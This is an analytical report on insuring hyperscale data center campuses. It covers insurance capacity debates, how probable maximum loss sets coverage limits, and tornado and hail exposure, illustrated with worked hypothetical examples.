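Even the higher premium forecasts are small compared with the loss a large campus could cause. If a disaster destroyed a fully insured $10 billion campus, the claim would use up almost all the data center premium that Aon expects worldwide in 2026. Insurers would have to rely on the rest of their business to pay it. Swiss Re Institute puts global commercial property premiums at $280 billion in 2024, so the same loss would be less than 4% of a year's premium in that wider market. A market that large and varied could absorb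 the loss, but an insurer that specialized in data centers probably could not.

### Whether capital is scarce

Insurers, brokers and analysts disagree about whether the market can keep up. Michael LaRocca of Swiss Re told a 2026 conference that demand was growing exponentially but capacity could not, Snape reported. S&P's Patricia Kwan told Snape that owners can't find $20 billion of cover for one location. Zurich North America also says there isn't enough capacity for the largest campuses, according to Risk & Insurance.

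George Haitsch of Willis was more optimistic in Insurance Journal's *Willis’ Haitsch* (2026), saying that the insurance market was "scaling along with the opportunity". Swiss Re Institute goes further, arguing that capital is available but that insurers hold back because they can't measure the risk with enough confidence. Hyperscale data centers have a short operating history, so insurers have few past losses to help them estimate how often accidents will happen or how much they will cost. Blum and Lederer add that insurers charge extra for this uncertainty.

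People within Swiss Re also disagree. Gianfranco Lot, the company's chief underwriting officer for property and casualty, said the industry could not cope with the demand. He was speaking at the same Monte Carlo briefing where Haegeli, who also heads the institute, talked about risk limits. Commercial interests may explain some of the differences in tone. A reinsurer can charge more if buyers believe capacity is scarce, while a broker with a new facility wants buyers to believe it can find enough.

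But the two positions are partly compatible, because capacity depends on price as well as capital, so it can be short even when capital is plentiful. Swiss Re's March report said the industry could support only a fraction of the limits that lenders wanted "at competitive rates", which leaves open how much more insurers would sell at higher rates. The institute also accepts that better data would not remove every obstacle. It classes uncertainty about measuring the risk as temporary, but the size of the largest possible loss and the build-up of exposure across policies as structural.

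Prices would help show which explanation is right. If capital is scarce, insurers should charge more for high limits on every kind of very large property, including the refineries and semiconductor plants they have covered for years. If measurement is the main problem, prices should be high mainly for data centers, and two campuses of similar value should get very different limits depending on how much engineering data their owners provide. Details of individual placements are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't easily make either comparison.

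Kunt's figures suggest that a lack of capital isn't the only constraint on cover. Marsh can place its highest limits, $8 billion or $9 billion, only if the owner forgoes delay-in-start-up cover. An $8 billion limit caps insurers' losses at $8 billion with or without delay cover, so adding it should have made little difference if capital were the only constraint. Lost income probably makes a claim for the full amount both more likely and harder to predict, so insurers either want a much higher price or refuse. This evidence isn't conclusive, because insurers also need more capital when a loss becomes more likely.

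The rapid growth of the facilities also suggests that capital is available. Aon's limit more than tripled between January and July 2026, too short a time for insurers to have learned much from new losses. However, advertised limits can rise when a broker adds capacity that already existed elsewhere. The total limits that owners bought, counting each insurer's share once, would be better evidence.

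A very large loss would be the clearest test of why limits are low. Kunt thought insurers could absorb a loss of $2 billion or $2.5 billion, but expected them to examine prices and terms more closely afterward. If prices rose and new investors quickly replaced the lost money, it would be hard to blame low limits on a shortage of capital. If insurers cut their limits even at much higher prices, they would probably be doubting their estimates of the risk. For limits up to about $8 billion or $9 billion, which insurers have shown some willingness to provide, the evidence so far favors Swiss Re Institute's explanation. For a campus worth $20 billion or more, full cover would require at least the entire world market as Nelson estimates it, so the size of the market is an obstacle however well insurers can measure the risk.

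## How the largest likely loss sets the amount of cover

An owner needs cover for the full value of a campus only if one event could destroy all of it. Because the buildings stand apart, most fires and storms would damage only some of them. Insurers and brokers therefore base the coverage limit on the probable maximum loss (PML), the largest loss they consider likely enough to plan for.

Insuring construction projects based on their probable maximum loss (PML) is a recent change. Owners used to insure them for their full replacement value, but Marsh's Sedat Kunt told ENR that this had become impossible: "You can't really buy $20 billion insurance on a $20 billion project." By his account, brokers turned to PML because not enough insurance was available, though full cover may also be unnecessary.

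### Two meanings of PML

An engineer can estimate a probable maximum loss (PML) by choosing an accident and working out what it would destroy. Suppose a $10 billion campus has five buildings worth $2 billion each, and each building has four data halls worth $500 million each. A battery catches fire in one hall. If the fire walls hold, the loss is $500 million, plus any smoke damage in neighboring halls. If they fail and the building burns down, the loss is $2 billion. Either figure could serve as the PML, depending on whether the engineer assumes the fire walls hold.

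Explosions raise the same problem. According to Global Reinsurance, an analysis of rockets, missiles and drones by the risk modeling firm Synthetik found that damage typically stays local if the structure holds, but can spread through much more of the facility if the blast gets inside.

A PML can also come from a probability curve, which gives the chance of a loss of each size in any one year. The 1-in-*T*-year loss is the amount that losses have a 1/*T* chance of exceeding in a year, and *T* is called the return period. A 1-in-1,000-year loss therefore has a yearly chance of 0.1%. If years are independent, the chance of exceeding it at least once in *n* years is

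1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*n*.

A campus that operates for 30 years has about a 3% chance of exceeding its 1-in-1,000-year loss at least once. One owner might accept that risk. But if an insurer covers part of forty such campuses, far enough apart for their losses to be independent, the chance that at least one of them exceeds its 1-in-1,000-year loss in the same period is about 70%.

Average annual loss is the mean loss over all years, including the many with no loss. It is the premium an insurer would need to break even in the long run if it had no expenses and needed no capital. An insurer can learn little from it about the worst years, and Moody's warns that some properties are highly exposed to extreme losses that aren't apparent from their averages.

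### From a site plan to a limit

A modeler starts with the location and value of each building. The modeler needs separate values rather than one total for the campus, because a storm that destroys an office does far less financial damage than one that destroys a hall full of servers. Mondaq's *Beyond Bricks And Mortar* cites an estimate of about $8 million for one of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin server racks. At that price, 300 racks in one hall would be worth $2.4 billion.

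Engineers then decide which parts of the site could burn together. They look at the gaps between buildings, the fire rating of the walls, the sprinklers and the location of the batteries. From this they estimate the probable maximum loss (PML) from fire.

For storms, the modeler needs damage curves, which give the share of a building's value that a certain wind speed or hail size would destroy. The contents have a separate curve. In *The last mile of exposure data enrichment*, Taylor explains that a building's construction type, age, height and floor area set a regional average for expected damage, and features such as the roof's shape and upkeep then adjust it. Taylor warns that people record some features more often when those features lower the expected loss, or enter a feature as absent when nobody has checked, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

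A computer next simulates thousands of years of storms. For each storm it estimates the wind and hail at every building, reads the damage from the curves and adds up the losses. Suppose it runs 20,000 years for the hypothetical campus, with these invented results:

| Loss in the year | Number of simulated years | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,740 | none |
| $20 million | 1,000 | $20 billion |
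| $200 million | 200 | $40 billion |
| $1 billion | 40 | $40 billion |
| $2.5 billion | 16 | $40 billion |
| $5 billion | 3 | $15 billion |
| $10 billion | 1 | $10 billion |

Losses over the 20,000 modeled years total $165 billion, an average of $8.25 million a year, or about 0.08% of the value of the campus. To find the 1-in-1,000-year loss, the modeler ranks the years from worst to best and takes the 20th (20,000 ÷ 1,000 = 20), which has a loss of $2.5 billion. Other return periods give very different losses.

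| Return period | Chance of a loss this large in 30 years | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 14% | $200 million |
| 500 years | 6% | $1 billion |
| 1,000 years | 3% | $2.5 billion |
| 5,000 years | 0.6% | $5 billion |

The choice of return period is then a matter of judgment. Moody's recommends using 1-in-200-year losses for stress tests and says that they prepare a company for "the truly catastrophic". At this campus, the 1-in-200-year loss would be only $200 million. For data centers, Blum and Lederer of Moody's use the 1-in-1,000-year loss, which here is more than twelve times as large. They let the final threshold depend on the lenders' appetite for risk.

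Finally, the owner compares the storm and fire figures and buys enough cover for the larger one. If the fire PML is the loss of one whole building, or $2 billion, and the storm figure is $2.5 billion, the owner needs a limit of $2.5 billion.

Kunt's starting limit for a real $10 billion project is also $2.5 billion. Kunt told ENR that most hyperscale campuses are in tornado country and need a probable maximum loss (PML) estimate for tornadoes as well as for fire. The article doesn't explain how Marsh arrived at $2.5 billion, but that amount would cover the total loss of a quarter of the site by value.

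Marsh's usual limits, $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion, vary much less than project values, which run from $5 billion to $25 billion. PML could explain part of this. If the owner of the hypothetical campus adds a sixth $2 billion building, well away from the others, the value rises to $12 billion but the worst fire still destroys only one building. With the same cover, the uninsured share grows, but the owner is no worse protected against fire. Insurers' caps don't rise with project size, so they would produce much the same pattern. Which explanation matters more can't be determined from Marsh's limits alone.

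### What Moody's found at a model campus

In June 2026, Blum, Lederer and two colleagues worked through an example for an imaginary hyperscale campus in the Dallas–Fort Worth area of Texas. They studied severe convective storms, which are thunderstorms that bring tornadoes, large hail or damaging straight-line wind. Their storm model simulates thousands of years of weather, and Moody's calibrated it with more than $50 billion of past insurance claims. They used a second model to represent damage to industrial facilities. This model is more specialized than the usual assumptions about commercial buildings, but Moody's didn't design it for hyperscale data centers.

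The example covers only property damage at a finished campus, before any deductible or limit. It leaves out construction, lost income, liability and cyberattacks.

Blum and Lederer conclude that both the average annual loss and the 1-in-1,000-year loss are likely to be "only a fraction" of the full replacement cost. They see this as a chance to reduce cover from full value to the probable maximum loss, and they expect the conclusion to hold beyond Dallas. But "a fraction" could mean 5% or 50%. On a $10 billion campus, 5% would be a $500 million limit, which insurers can easily provide, while 50% would be a $5 billion limit, which very few projects have exceeded.

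The paper also tested how far the results depend on the modeler's choices, using loss cost (the average annual loss as a percentage of value) as the measure.

| Assumption | Loss cost compared with the default |
|---|---|
| Most resilient contents | about 0.8 times |
| Most fragile contents | about 1.6 times |
| More of the value in the building | about 1.35 times |
| More of the value in the contents | about 0.55 times |

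The fragility of the contents matters most for tornadoes and straight-line wind, and less for hail. Nobody has much experience of how badly a torn roof damages the newest servers and their cooling pipes, so a modeler could defend a wide range of fragility settings. Changing those settings alone could move the invented $8.25 million average above to anywhere from $6.6 million to $13.2 million.

In the Dallas example, moving value from the building to the contents lowers the average annual loss, even though servers are easier to ruin than concrete. This is because hail mostly damages the roof and the equipment in the yard, which both count as part of the building. If more of the same total value is inside, hail can reach less of it. The rarest losses could still grow, since a violent tornado can reach the servers too. A lower average annual loss therefore doesn't necessarily justify a lower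 limit.

Blum and Lederer also compared modeling a campus as one location with modeling it as several. They say such modeling choices affect the size and volatility of losses as well as the average.

Suppose every point on the hypothetical campus has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of being in a tornado's path, and a tornado destroys half the value of whatever it hits. (The real chance of a tornado that strong is lower.) If the modeler enters the whole campus as one point, a tornado in the model hits everything or nothing. A hit costs $5 billion and happens on average once in 1,000 years, so the average annual loss is $5 million.

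Now suppose the modeler enters the five buildings separately, and each tornado that reaches the campus hits two of them. A hit costs $2 billion and happens once in 400 years. The average annual loss is still $5 million, but the 1-in-1,000-year loss falls from $5 billion to $2 billion. An owner who buys cover up to that loss would buy 2.5 times as much under the cruder method. On other sites, a modeler could understate the loss, for example by simulating storms separately for each building and so never counting damage to two buildings in the same storm.

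The value of the contents is also uncertain. Blum and Lederer note that the cost of replacing GPUs has swung sharply over the past two years. Because a hall holds thousands of identical parts, a price change affects nearly all of its contents at once. If GPU prices rise by 30%, a PML made up mostly of servers rises by almost as much, and a limit that was adequate when the owner bought it may become too low.

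### Why a top layer is expensive

Insurance cover above the 1-in-1,000-year loss almost never pays out. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical campus has a $2.5 billion limit and considers buying another $2.5 billion on top. Losses exceed $2.5 billion only four times in the 20,000 simulated years, and each time the extra layer pays in full. Those claims total $10 billion, so the layer's expected loss is $500,000 a year, or 0.02% of its limit.

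No insurer would sell the layer for $500,000, because insurers need capital to back a promise to pay $2.5 billion in any year. The same capital backs many policies, so suppose insurers set aside 10% of the limit, or $250 million, including the premium. The formula and 8% return from the earlier comparison of one campus with a thousand small properties give a premium of ($0.5 million + $20 million) ÷ 1.08, or about $19 million a year. That is 38 times the expected loss, and almost all of it pays for capital. Insurers would need about 130 years of premiums to cover one full claim.

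The first $500 million of cover, at the bottom of the tower, works differently from the extra layer. The table compares the two, using the same 10% assumption and no deductible.

| | First $500 million | $2.5 billion above $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated years with a claim | 1,260 | 4 |
| Expected yearly loss | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Yearly premium | $7.9 million | $19 million |
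| Premium ÷ limit | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Premium ÷ expected loss | 1.7 | 38 |

Per dollar of limit, the top layer is cheaper. Per dollar of expected claims, it costs more than twenty times as much.

In this calculation, the premium depends more on how much capital insurers set aside than on how often they expect claims. If the storm model is wrong and claims on the top layer are ten times as frequent as it predicts, the expected loss rises to $5 million but the premium rises only from $19 million to $23 million. If insurers instead decide that they need to set aside 20% of the limit, perhaps because they have too many other policies in the same storm zone, the premium nearly doubles to $37.5 million. Better data on one campus would therefore lower the price of its top layer mainly by persuading insurers that they can safely hold less capital against it.

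A large technology company could reasonably refuse to pay $19 million a year to avoid an average loss of $500,000, because its other businesses already diversify the risk, much as an insurer's other policies do. A developer whose only asset is the campus might pay it, since an uninsured loss of $2.5 billion would bankrupt it.

### Over-insured with most of the value uninsured

Willis (2026) blames over-insurance on owners who buy cover before anyone has fully measured their risk. Rosanes reports the broker's view that buyers now treat the $15 billion that insurers could provide as a target when they should question it. Two campuses of similar size can have very different likely losses, depending on their location and construction.

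For the hypothetical campus, a $2.5 billion limit leaves 75% of the value uninsured. But losses exceed the limit in only four of the 20,000 years, and the excess totals $15 billion out of $165 billion in losses. The owner therefore bears only 9% of the average annual loss, even though it would bear 75% of a total loss. Doubling the limit would reduce the 9% to 3% and cost about $19 million a year.

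Suppose the model is right and the owner of the $10 billion campus buys a $4 billion limit. If the owner treats the 1-in-1,000-year loss of $2.5 billion as the largest worth insuring, the limit is $1.5 billion too high by Willis's standard, even though 60% of the campus is uninsured by the measure in the "up to half" headline.

Willis recommends that some owners spend money on protecting the building instead of buying higher limits. Flood defenses, stronger roofs and other protection can often reduce risk more than a higher limit does, especially if the owner includes them in the original design. They prevent losses that insurance would only pay for, and they lower the probable maximum loss, so the owner needs less cover. Willis says that clients who followed this approach got better financing terms, and that some lowered their limits after the analysis. Risk & Insurance repeated those results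 without saying how many clients there were or how far the limits fell, so the results show that over-insurance exists but not that it is common.

Willis sells this kind of analysis, so it has a reason to say that buyers need more of it. But brokers often earn commissions on premiums, so advising clients to buy less cover can cost them money. The claim that buyers could buy less is plausible for a well-spaced campus with few natural hazards, particularly where lenders have insisted on cover for the full cost of construction. Swiss Re, which has no obvious interest in smaller policies, also says that maximum loss scenarios are much lower than the limits lenders demand.

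### Where PML can go wrong

The case for a low limit depends on the accuracy of the probable maximum loss (PML) estimate behind it, which is hard to check because the new campuses have a short history. Musselwhite (2026) reported in *Managing and pricing data centre risk remains a key challenge* that Brandan Holmes of Moody's saw the campuses' unusual engineering as a further obstacle. According to ENR, the sector has not yet suffered a major loss at hyperscale.

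A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that disasters are rare. Suppose fifty large data center campuses had each operated for two years without one, which makes 100 campus-years. Even if each campus had a 3% chance of a disaster every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in that time. To rule out a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, insurers would need about 3,000 campus-years without a disaster.

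Storm models use decades of weather records as well as claims from data centers, and engineers can learn something about how a data center's roof will behave from damage to warehouses and factories. The models are weaker at estimating damage to what is inside. A modeler may know how often a 150-mile-per-hour wind will strike a site and still have to guess how much of the cooling system and how many servers the owner would have to replace.

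Fire scenarios have a similar weakness. Some new server racks contain their own lithium-ion backup batteries, which Swiss Re describes as a source of ignition that data halls didn't have before. In January 2026, FM raised the fire resistance it recommends for data center walls from one hour to two. A PML that assumes a one-hour wall will stop a fire may therefore be too low. If that wall failed at the hypothetical campus, the loss would be $2 billion instead of $500 million.

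Spacing buildings apart protects them much less from tornadoes than from fire. A probable maximum loss (PML) for fire typically assumes damage to one building or part of one, but Swiss Re notes that a tornado and its debris can easily cross the gaps and damage several. In Hindustan Times' *The next big opportunity in data centers*, Karen Clark, who runs a catastrophe modeling firm, said that developers cannot protect buildings from the most severe tornadoes. They rely on the low chance that one will hit a particular site.

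ENR cites a Swiss Re estimate that natural catastrophes could cause losses of close to $10 billion at a single data center site, almost three times the top of Marsh's usual range. One storm could therefore cost more than a limit of $2.5 billion or $3.5 billion. The estimate doesn't refute Marsh's limits, because it may describe a much larger campus or a much rarer storm than the ones Marsh plans for.

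The word "maximum" in PML is misleading for the same reason. At the hypothetical campus, the 1-in-1,000-year loss is $2.5 billion, but the average loss in the worst 20 of the 20,000 years is $3.25 billion, and the single worst year costs $10 billion. Another campus could have the same PML and no larger losses. An owner who sees only the PML can't tell the two campuses apart, so it makes sense to also ask the modeler for the losses at longer return periods.

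PML also depends on which losses the modeler counts. Christian Kolbe, head of construction claims at Allianz Commercial, says that insurers have to consider both a building's value and how much value and dependency is concentrated in and around it (Allianz Commercial, 2026). A small fire in a shared substation might destroy $50 million of equipment and stop every hall on the campus, but a PML for property damage would include only the $50 million.

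### When the uninsured share is a gap

An uninsured share of a campus's value becomes a problem when a realistic loss is larger than the limit and the owner can't afford the difference. A simple measure is

shortfall = PML − limit − the loss the owner can bear,

or zero if the result is negative. With a PML of $5 billion, a limit of $2.5 billion and a developer that can bear $500 million, the shortfall is $2 billion. If a hyperscaler with ample cash owns the same campus under the same policy, there is no shortfall. The uninsured share is 75% in both cases.

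A real shortfall isn't always caused by a shortage of insurance. If insurers offer the developer another $2 billion of cover at a price that reflects the expected loss and a normal return on capital, and the developer declines, the developer has chosen to take the risk. There is a shortage if nobody will sell the cover, or if insurers charge much more than that because they have reached their caps or don't trust the data.

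By this test, a $10 billion campus with Marsh's starting limit may have no gap. If its PML is about a quarter of its value, $2.5 billion of cover is enough, and insurers readily provide that much. Swiss Re's figures imply that one of the largest campuses, finished and with its servers, is worth roughly $40 billion. A quarter of that is $10 billion, which is more than the $8.5 billion in the largest reported packages. Kunt gave the $2.5 billion figure only for a $10 billion project, and the fraction should be smaller on a site with many well-separated buildings. But the risk of a wide tornado could keep the fraction from being much smaller, and then the owners of the largest campuses would be short of cover even for losses they have good reason to plan for.

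## Tornadoes, hail and clusters of campuses

How often a wide tornado hits a campus depends on where developers build, and much of the new construction is in parts of the United States where severe convective storms are common.

### Why developers are moving inland

Developers are putting 64% of the capacity they now have under construction in "frontier markets" such as West Texas, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Ohio, and only the remaining 36% in established hubs like Northern Virginia, according to Zurich North America's *Data center risks right now* (2026). The property firm JLL found the same share across North America at the end of 2025, according to Commercial Property Executive's *Data Center Expansions Push the Sector Into New Territory*. Data Center Frontier's *Hyperscale and AI Demand Push North American Data Centers Toward Industrial Scale* (2026) reports that JLL counted about 35 gigawatts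 (GW) of capacity under construction, measured by the electricity the data centers can draw. About 22 GW of that was therefore in frontier markets. One very large campus can draw 2 GW, which Zurich compares to the demand of Austin, Texas.

Technology companies typically look for affordable land and accessible power, which leads them to disaster-prone states such as Texas, according to Hindustan Times. Southern states also offer tax incentives, according to TechRadar's *56% of new US data centers could be built in "high risk" disaster-prone states*, and JLL found that easier permits draw developers to the frontier markets. Swiss Re also cites demand for renewable energy as a reason. The open plains that suit wind and solar farms also get many of the country's tornadoes and hailstorms.

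Local opposition also affects where data centers are built. Swiss Re Institute expects that a developer who can't get a permit in one place will usually build elsewhere, and cites the moratorium on new hyperscale data centers that New York State announced in July 2026.

JLL separated the markets by how established they are, so the 64% does not measure storm risk. Some established hubs are exposed too. Allianz Commercial's *Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure risks* (2026) lists Northern Virginia among the fast-growing markets with the highest climate exposure. Northern Virginia's "Data Centre Alley" already has 13% of the world's capacity, according to Clyde & Co. Swiss Re Institute finds that Texas and Virginia together have more than 40% of current and planned US capacity, and JLL expects Texas to overtake Virginia as the world's largest market by 2030.

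### What the exposure studies measure

Estimates of how many data centers face severe weather vary widely. *Data Center Investors Underestimate Climate Risk, Report Says* (Naik, 2026) describes a study of about 2,600 planned sites worldwide, which put just over 150 of them, or about 6%, at high physical climate risk. First Street's *Climate Risk in Global Data Center Markets* found that 79% of world capacity is exposed to acute hazards such as floods. The 6% includes only sites at high risk, chiefly from coastal flooding, river flooding and heat, while the 79% covers a much wider range of exposure. Neither figure measures how many American campuses are at risk from tornadoes and hail.

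Swiss Re matched the US Department of Energy's county figures for existing and planned data center capacity to its own hazard maps for hail and tornadoes. More than a quarter of the capacity is in places that average three or more days of large hail a year, based on 64 years of weather data. About 40% is in places with three or more days a year of tornadoes rated EF1 or stronger. The Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale rates tornadoes from EF0 to EF5 by the damage they leave. An EF1 tornado can strip a roof, and an EF4 can level a well-built house.

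MS Amlin, a specialist insurer at Lloyd's, sorted about 670 planned or unfinished data center projects by state. It found that 56% of them, worth nearly $800 billion, are in states with a high risk of hurricanes, severe convective storms, earthquakes or winter storms. For severe convective storms alone, the figures are 51% and $670 billion, according to Actuarial Post's *51% of planned US data centres at risk of destructive storms*.

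State-level risk ratings are crude. If Texas counts as high-risk for hurricanes, so does a campus in Abilene, hundreds of miles from the coast. MS Amlin's shares for the four hazards add up to 102%, but only 56% of projects face any of them, which means many projects must be in states it rates as high-risk for two or more.

Some of MS Amlin's published numbers are also inconsistent. It counts 320 projects in states with a high risk of severe convective storms, which is 48% of 670, not 51%. It values the existing data centers in those states at almost $20 billion and calls the planned ones nearly 40 times as valuable, but $670 billion is about 34 times $20 billion. The $20 billion is also surprisingly low. At the worldwide average of about $180 million per data center, it amounts to only about 110 data centers, so MS Amlin probably left out many existing sites.

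Esparza, Li and colleagues at Texas A&M University used a much finer map in *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (2025). They matched 2,660 existing data centers to census tracts, small areas with a few thousand residents each, and looked for hot spots, where a tract with a high risk score has neighbors that also score high. TechRadar reports that 34% of the data centers were in hurricane hot spots, 30% in tornado hot spots and 29% in earthquake hot spots. The safest counties the team identified were in northern Minnesota and Michigan's Upper Peninsula.

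Those percentages are hard to apply to new campuses because of how the score is calculated. The Federal Emergency Management Agency starts with the expected yearly loss in dollars and adjusts it for how vulnerable and resilient the residents are. A tornado costs more in a suburb than in a wheat field, so the suburb scores higher even if tornadoes are equally common in both. A wheat field chosen for a $20 billion campus keeps its low score until the campus is built. NYU Tandon's *Map Shows Built-Up Areas With Most Data Centers* puts 97.5% of existing data centers in cities, so the Texas A&M results describe the older, smaller sites better than the new ones.

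Jupiter Intelligence's study of operating data centers estimates that floods, wind and wildfires cause about $4.4 billion in losses worldwide each year. North America has 44% of the property value but only 17% of the potential loss. If that share also applies to annual losses, North America would lose about $750 million a year. China has 17% of the value and 49% of the potential loss, mainly because many of its data centers are on flood plains and low-lying deltas. Per dollar of property, the modeled risk in China is more than seven times as high as in North America.

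Those results may make American campuses look safer than they are. Naik does not list hail among the hazards, and a model of operating sites leaves out the campuses still being built in Texas. Wahib Ghazni, who wrote the report, said climate risk is "simply not a priority" for investors. One reason may be that their loans are usually short, while Jupiter expects much of the increase in losses to come later.

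| Study | What it covers | Unit of the map | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re | Existing and planned US capacity | County | About 40% with frequent tornado days, over 25% with frequent large hail |
| Actuarial Post, on MS Amlin | About 670 planned or unfinished US projects | State | 51% in states with a high risk of severe convective storms |
| Esparza and colleagues | 2,660 existing US sites | Census tract | 30% in tornado hot spots |
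| Naik, on Jupiter Intelligence | More than 14,000 operating sites worldwide | Data center | $4.4 billion a year from flood, wind and wildfire |

Developers may never build some of the projects in these studies. In a note, Swiss Re acknowledges the Department of Energy's warning that the completion rate of planned projects is highly uncertain. Swiss Re Institute cites reports that close to 40% of the projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing late, and that by April builders had not started more than 60% of those due in 2027.

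Cancellations would reduce the amount of exposed property more than the exposed share. Suppose tornado zones contain 25% of 50 GW of existing capacity and 47.5% of 100 GW of planned capacity. The exposed capacity is then 60 GW, or 40% of the total. If developers build only half of the planned capacity, and cancellations are spread evenly across locations, exposed capacity falls to 36 GW but the share falls only to 36%. MS Amlin's $670 billion figure for exposed property is therefore less reliable than its 51% figure for the exposed share. Capacity already under construction is more likely to be completed, since customers have committed to 92% of it (Batson, 2026, *North America Data Center Report*).

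### From a tornado day to a strike on a campus

A tornado day is a day when a tornado touches down somewhere in the area. Most tornadoes damage only a narrow strip of that area, so a place with three tornado days a year is struck fewer than three times a year.

To estimate how often a tornado hits a particular campus, let *N* be the number of tornadoes a year in a region and *A* the region's area. Let *a* be the average area that a tornado covers, enlarged to allow for the size of the campus. If tornadoes are equally likely everywhere in the region, then

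yearly strike rate = *N* × *a* ÷ *A*.

The enlargement matters because a tornado only has to clip one corner of a campus to damage it. For a straight path of length *L* and width *w*, and a square campus with sides of length *s* parallel to the path,

*a* = (*L* + *s*) × (*w* + *s*).

A modeler would take these inputs from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's tornado records. Suppose a region of 10,000 square miles, about the size of Massachusetts, has three tornadoes of EF1 or stronger a year. Each travels 6 miles and is 0.2 miles wide, so its path covers 1.2 square miles. A campus one mile square raises *a* to (6 + 1) × (0.2 + 1) = 8.4 square miles, and the strike rate is 3 × 8.4 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.25% a year.

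The table compares this campus with a single small building and with a campus three miles long and one mile wide, the same length as Zurich North America's illustrative 20-building campus.

| Target | Enlarged area *a* | Yearly strike rate | Average time between strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small building | 1.2 square miles | 0.04% | 2,800 years |
| Campus, 1 mile by 1 mile | 8.4 square miles | 0.25% | 400 years |
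| Campus, 3 miles by 1, long side along the path | 10.8 square miles | 0.32% | 310 years |
| Campus, 3 miles by 1, long side across the path | 22.4 square miles | 0.67% | 150 years |

A tornado is seven times as likely to hit the square campus as a small building in the same region. A modeler who enters a campus as a single point would miss this difference. Turning the long campus across the usual direction of storms doubles its strike rate, but a tornado crossing its width would probably damage fewer buildings than one running along its length.

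Over 30 years, the square campus has about a 7% chance of at least one strike. A lender with a five-year loan faces only about a 1% chance, which helps explain why lenders may worry less than owners. An insurer with shares in forty such campuses, all far apart, should expect a strike on one about once a decade.

A strike every 400 years is frequent enough to affect a limit based on the 1-in-1,000-year loss. If tornadoes were the only hazard, about four strikes in ten would cost more than that. Violent tornadoes are much rarer. Suppose one tornado in a hundred is an EF4 or stronger, with a path 30 miles long and half a mile wide. The enlarged area is 46.5 square miles, but *N* is only 0.03, so a violent tornado would reach the campus about once in 7,200 years. A limit set at the 1-in-1,000-year loss could leave much of the damage from such a storm uninsured.

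Converting Swiss Re's tornado days into a strike rate with the formula requires the area over which Swiss Re counted them, which it doesn't state. Swiss Re Institute's hail map uses squares about 25 kilometers a side, or 240 square miles. If the tornado map used the same squares, three tornadoes a year would hit a one-mile campus about once a decade. Insurers would then often be paying for tornado damage to campuses, which they are not, so the tornado days must refer to a much larger area. A single day can also bring several tornadoes, which would make *N* larger than the number of days.

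Hail is far more likely than a tornado to reach a particular campus. If a 25-kilometer square has three large-hail days a year, and hail covers a tenth of the square each time, a small site there would get large hail about once every three years. Hail can therefore dominate a campus's average annual loss, even though the campus's rarest losses come mainly from tornadoes.

### How a storm damages a data center

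Data centers have very large, nearly flat roofs with many openings for pipes, cables and ventilation. Hail can puncture the roof covering, and wind can peel it back or tear off equipment and leave a hole. Rain then runs into the halls below. Swiss Re stresses how sensitive the electronics are to humidity, so a hole that would only wet some stock in a warehouse could ruin several rows of servers in a data center.

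Much of the cooling plant is outdoors or on the roof, where hail and debris can hit it directly. If a storm wrecks the cooling equipment, the data hall can't run even if its roof is intact. Zurich lists rooftop air-conditioning units, cooling towers and solar installations among the exposed parts.

Weather can damage a data center without a direct hit from a storm. At one unfinished data center that Zurich insured, workers had stored equipment in unheated rooms. After a sudden cold spell, the temperature rose quickly, and condensation formed on sensitive parts and corroded them.

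Outdoor equipment and loose construction materials add to the debris that a tornado carries from one building to the next, so a half-finished hall may endanger the finished one beside it.

### Building for hail and for EF4 tornadoes

Owners can do a good deal to limit hail damage. Jimmy Durkin of Zurich's risk engineering unit suggests installing hail guards, metal protectors and hail-rated roofs during construction. At a site that gets large hail every few years, this protection could prevent damage many times over the life of the campus. Most of the savings would go directly to the owner, since many hail losses would be smaller than the deductible.

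Building a whole campus to withstand an EF4 tornado is much harder to justify. The force of wind on a wall grows with the square of the wind speed. EF4 winds of 166 to 200 miles per hour push 2.3 to 3.3 times as hard as the strongest EF1 winds, which reach 110, and they carry heavier debris. The walls, the roof and every connection between them would have to be stronger. The cooling equipment also needs open air, so the owner can't simply enclose it in concrete.

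The average benefit of full protection is small. If an EF4 tornado would cause $5 billion of damage to the hypothetical campus once in 7,200 years, full protection would prevent about $700,000 of losses a year, or $21 million over 30 years, which is 0.2% of the value of a $10 billion campus. Relying on the odds, as Karen Clark says developers do, is sensible if only average losses matter.

Lower insurance premiums could change that calculation. In the earlier example, an extra $2.5 billion of cover for the rarest losses cost $19 million a year. An owner who could safely do without it would save $570 million over 30 years, which might pay for much stronger buildings. But insurers and lenders would first have to believe that the stronger design works, and nobody has tested a hyperscale campus against an EF4 tornado.

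Partial protection may be a better use of the money. A tornado's rating reflects the worst damage along its path, but winds over most of the path are weaker. Halls that can survive an EF2 would escape the worst damage in many strikes by stronger tornadoes. An owner could also put spare cooling equipment at opposite ends of the site, so that a tornado with a narrow path is less likely to destroy all of it.

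### Storm losses so far

Patrick McBride, who leads Zurich's international construction business, said that severe weather had been the leading cause of loss in the insurer's US builders' risk policies for data centers for three years. Before that, it was not in the top three. A tornado at a data center site was one of the leading causes of loss across Zurich's builders' risk business in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in June that severe weather was the leading cause of loss in Zurich's US data center portfolio, without limiting the finding to construction.

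Allianz Commercial ranked the causes of loss differently in its analysis of about $800 million in insurance industry claims. Fire caused well over half of the cost, and natural catastrophes came second. Both companies could be right, because Zurich's results cover recent American construction, much of it in storm-prone places and without finished roofs, while Allianz's analysis covers data center claims more broadly. As the new campuses open, weather may also account for a growing share of losses at operating data centers.

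Individual losses have been modest compared with the value of a campus. Allianz describes damage to external cooling systems at a hyperscale facility that cost between $50 million and $100 million, but doesn't say if weather caused it. It says major fires and natural catastrophes can already cause losses in the hundreds of millions. Swiss Re Institute notes that wind, hail and utility outages have all led to claims, and that the lost income often exceeded the physical damage.

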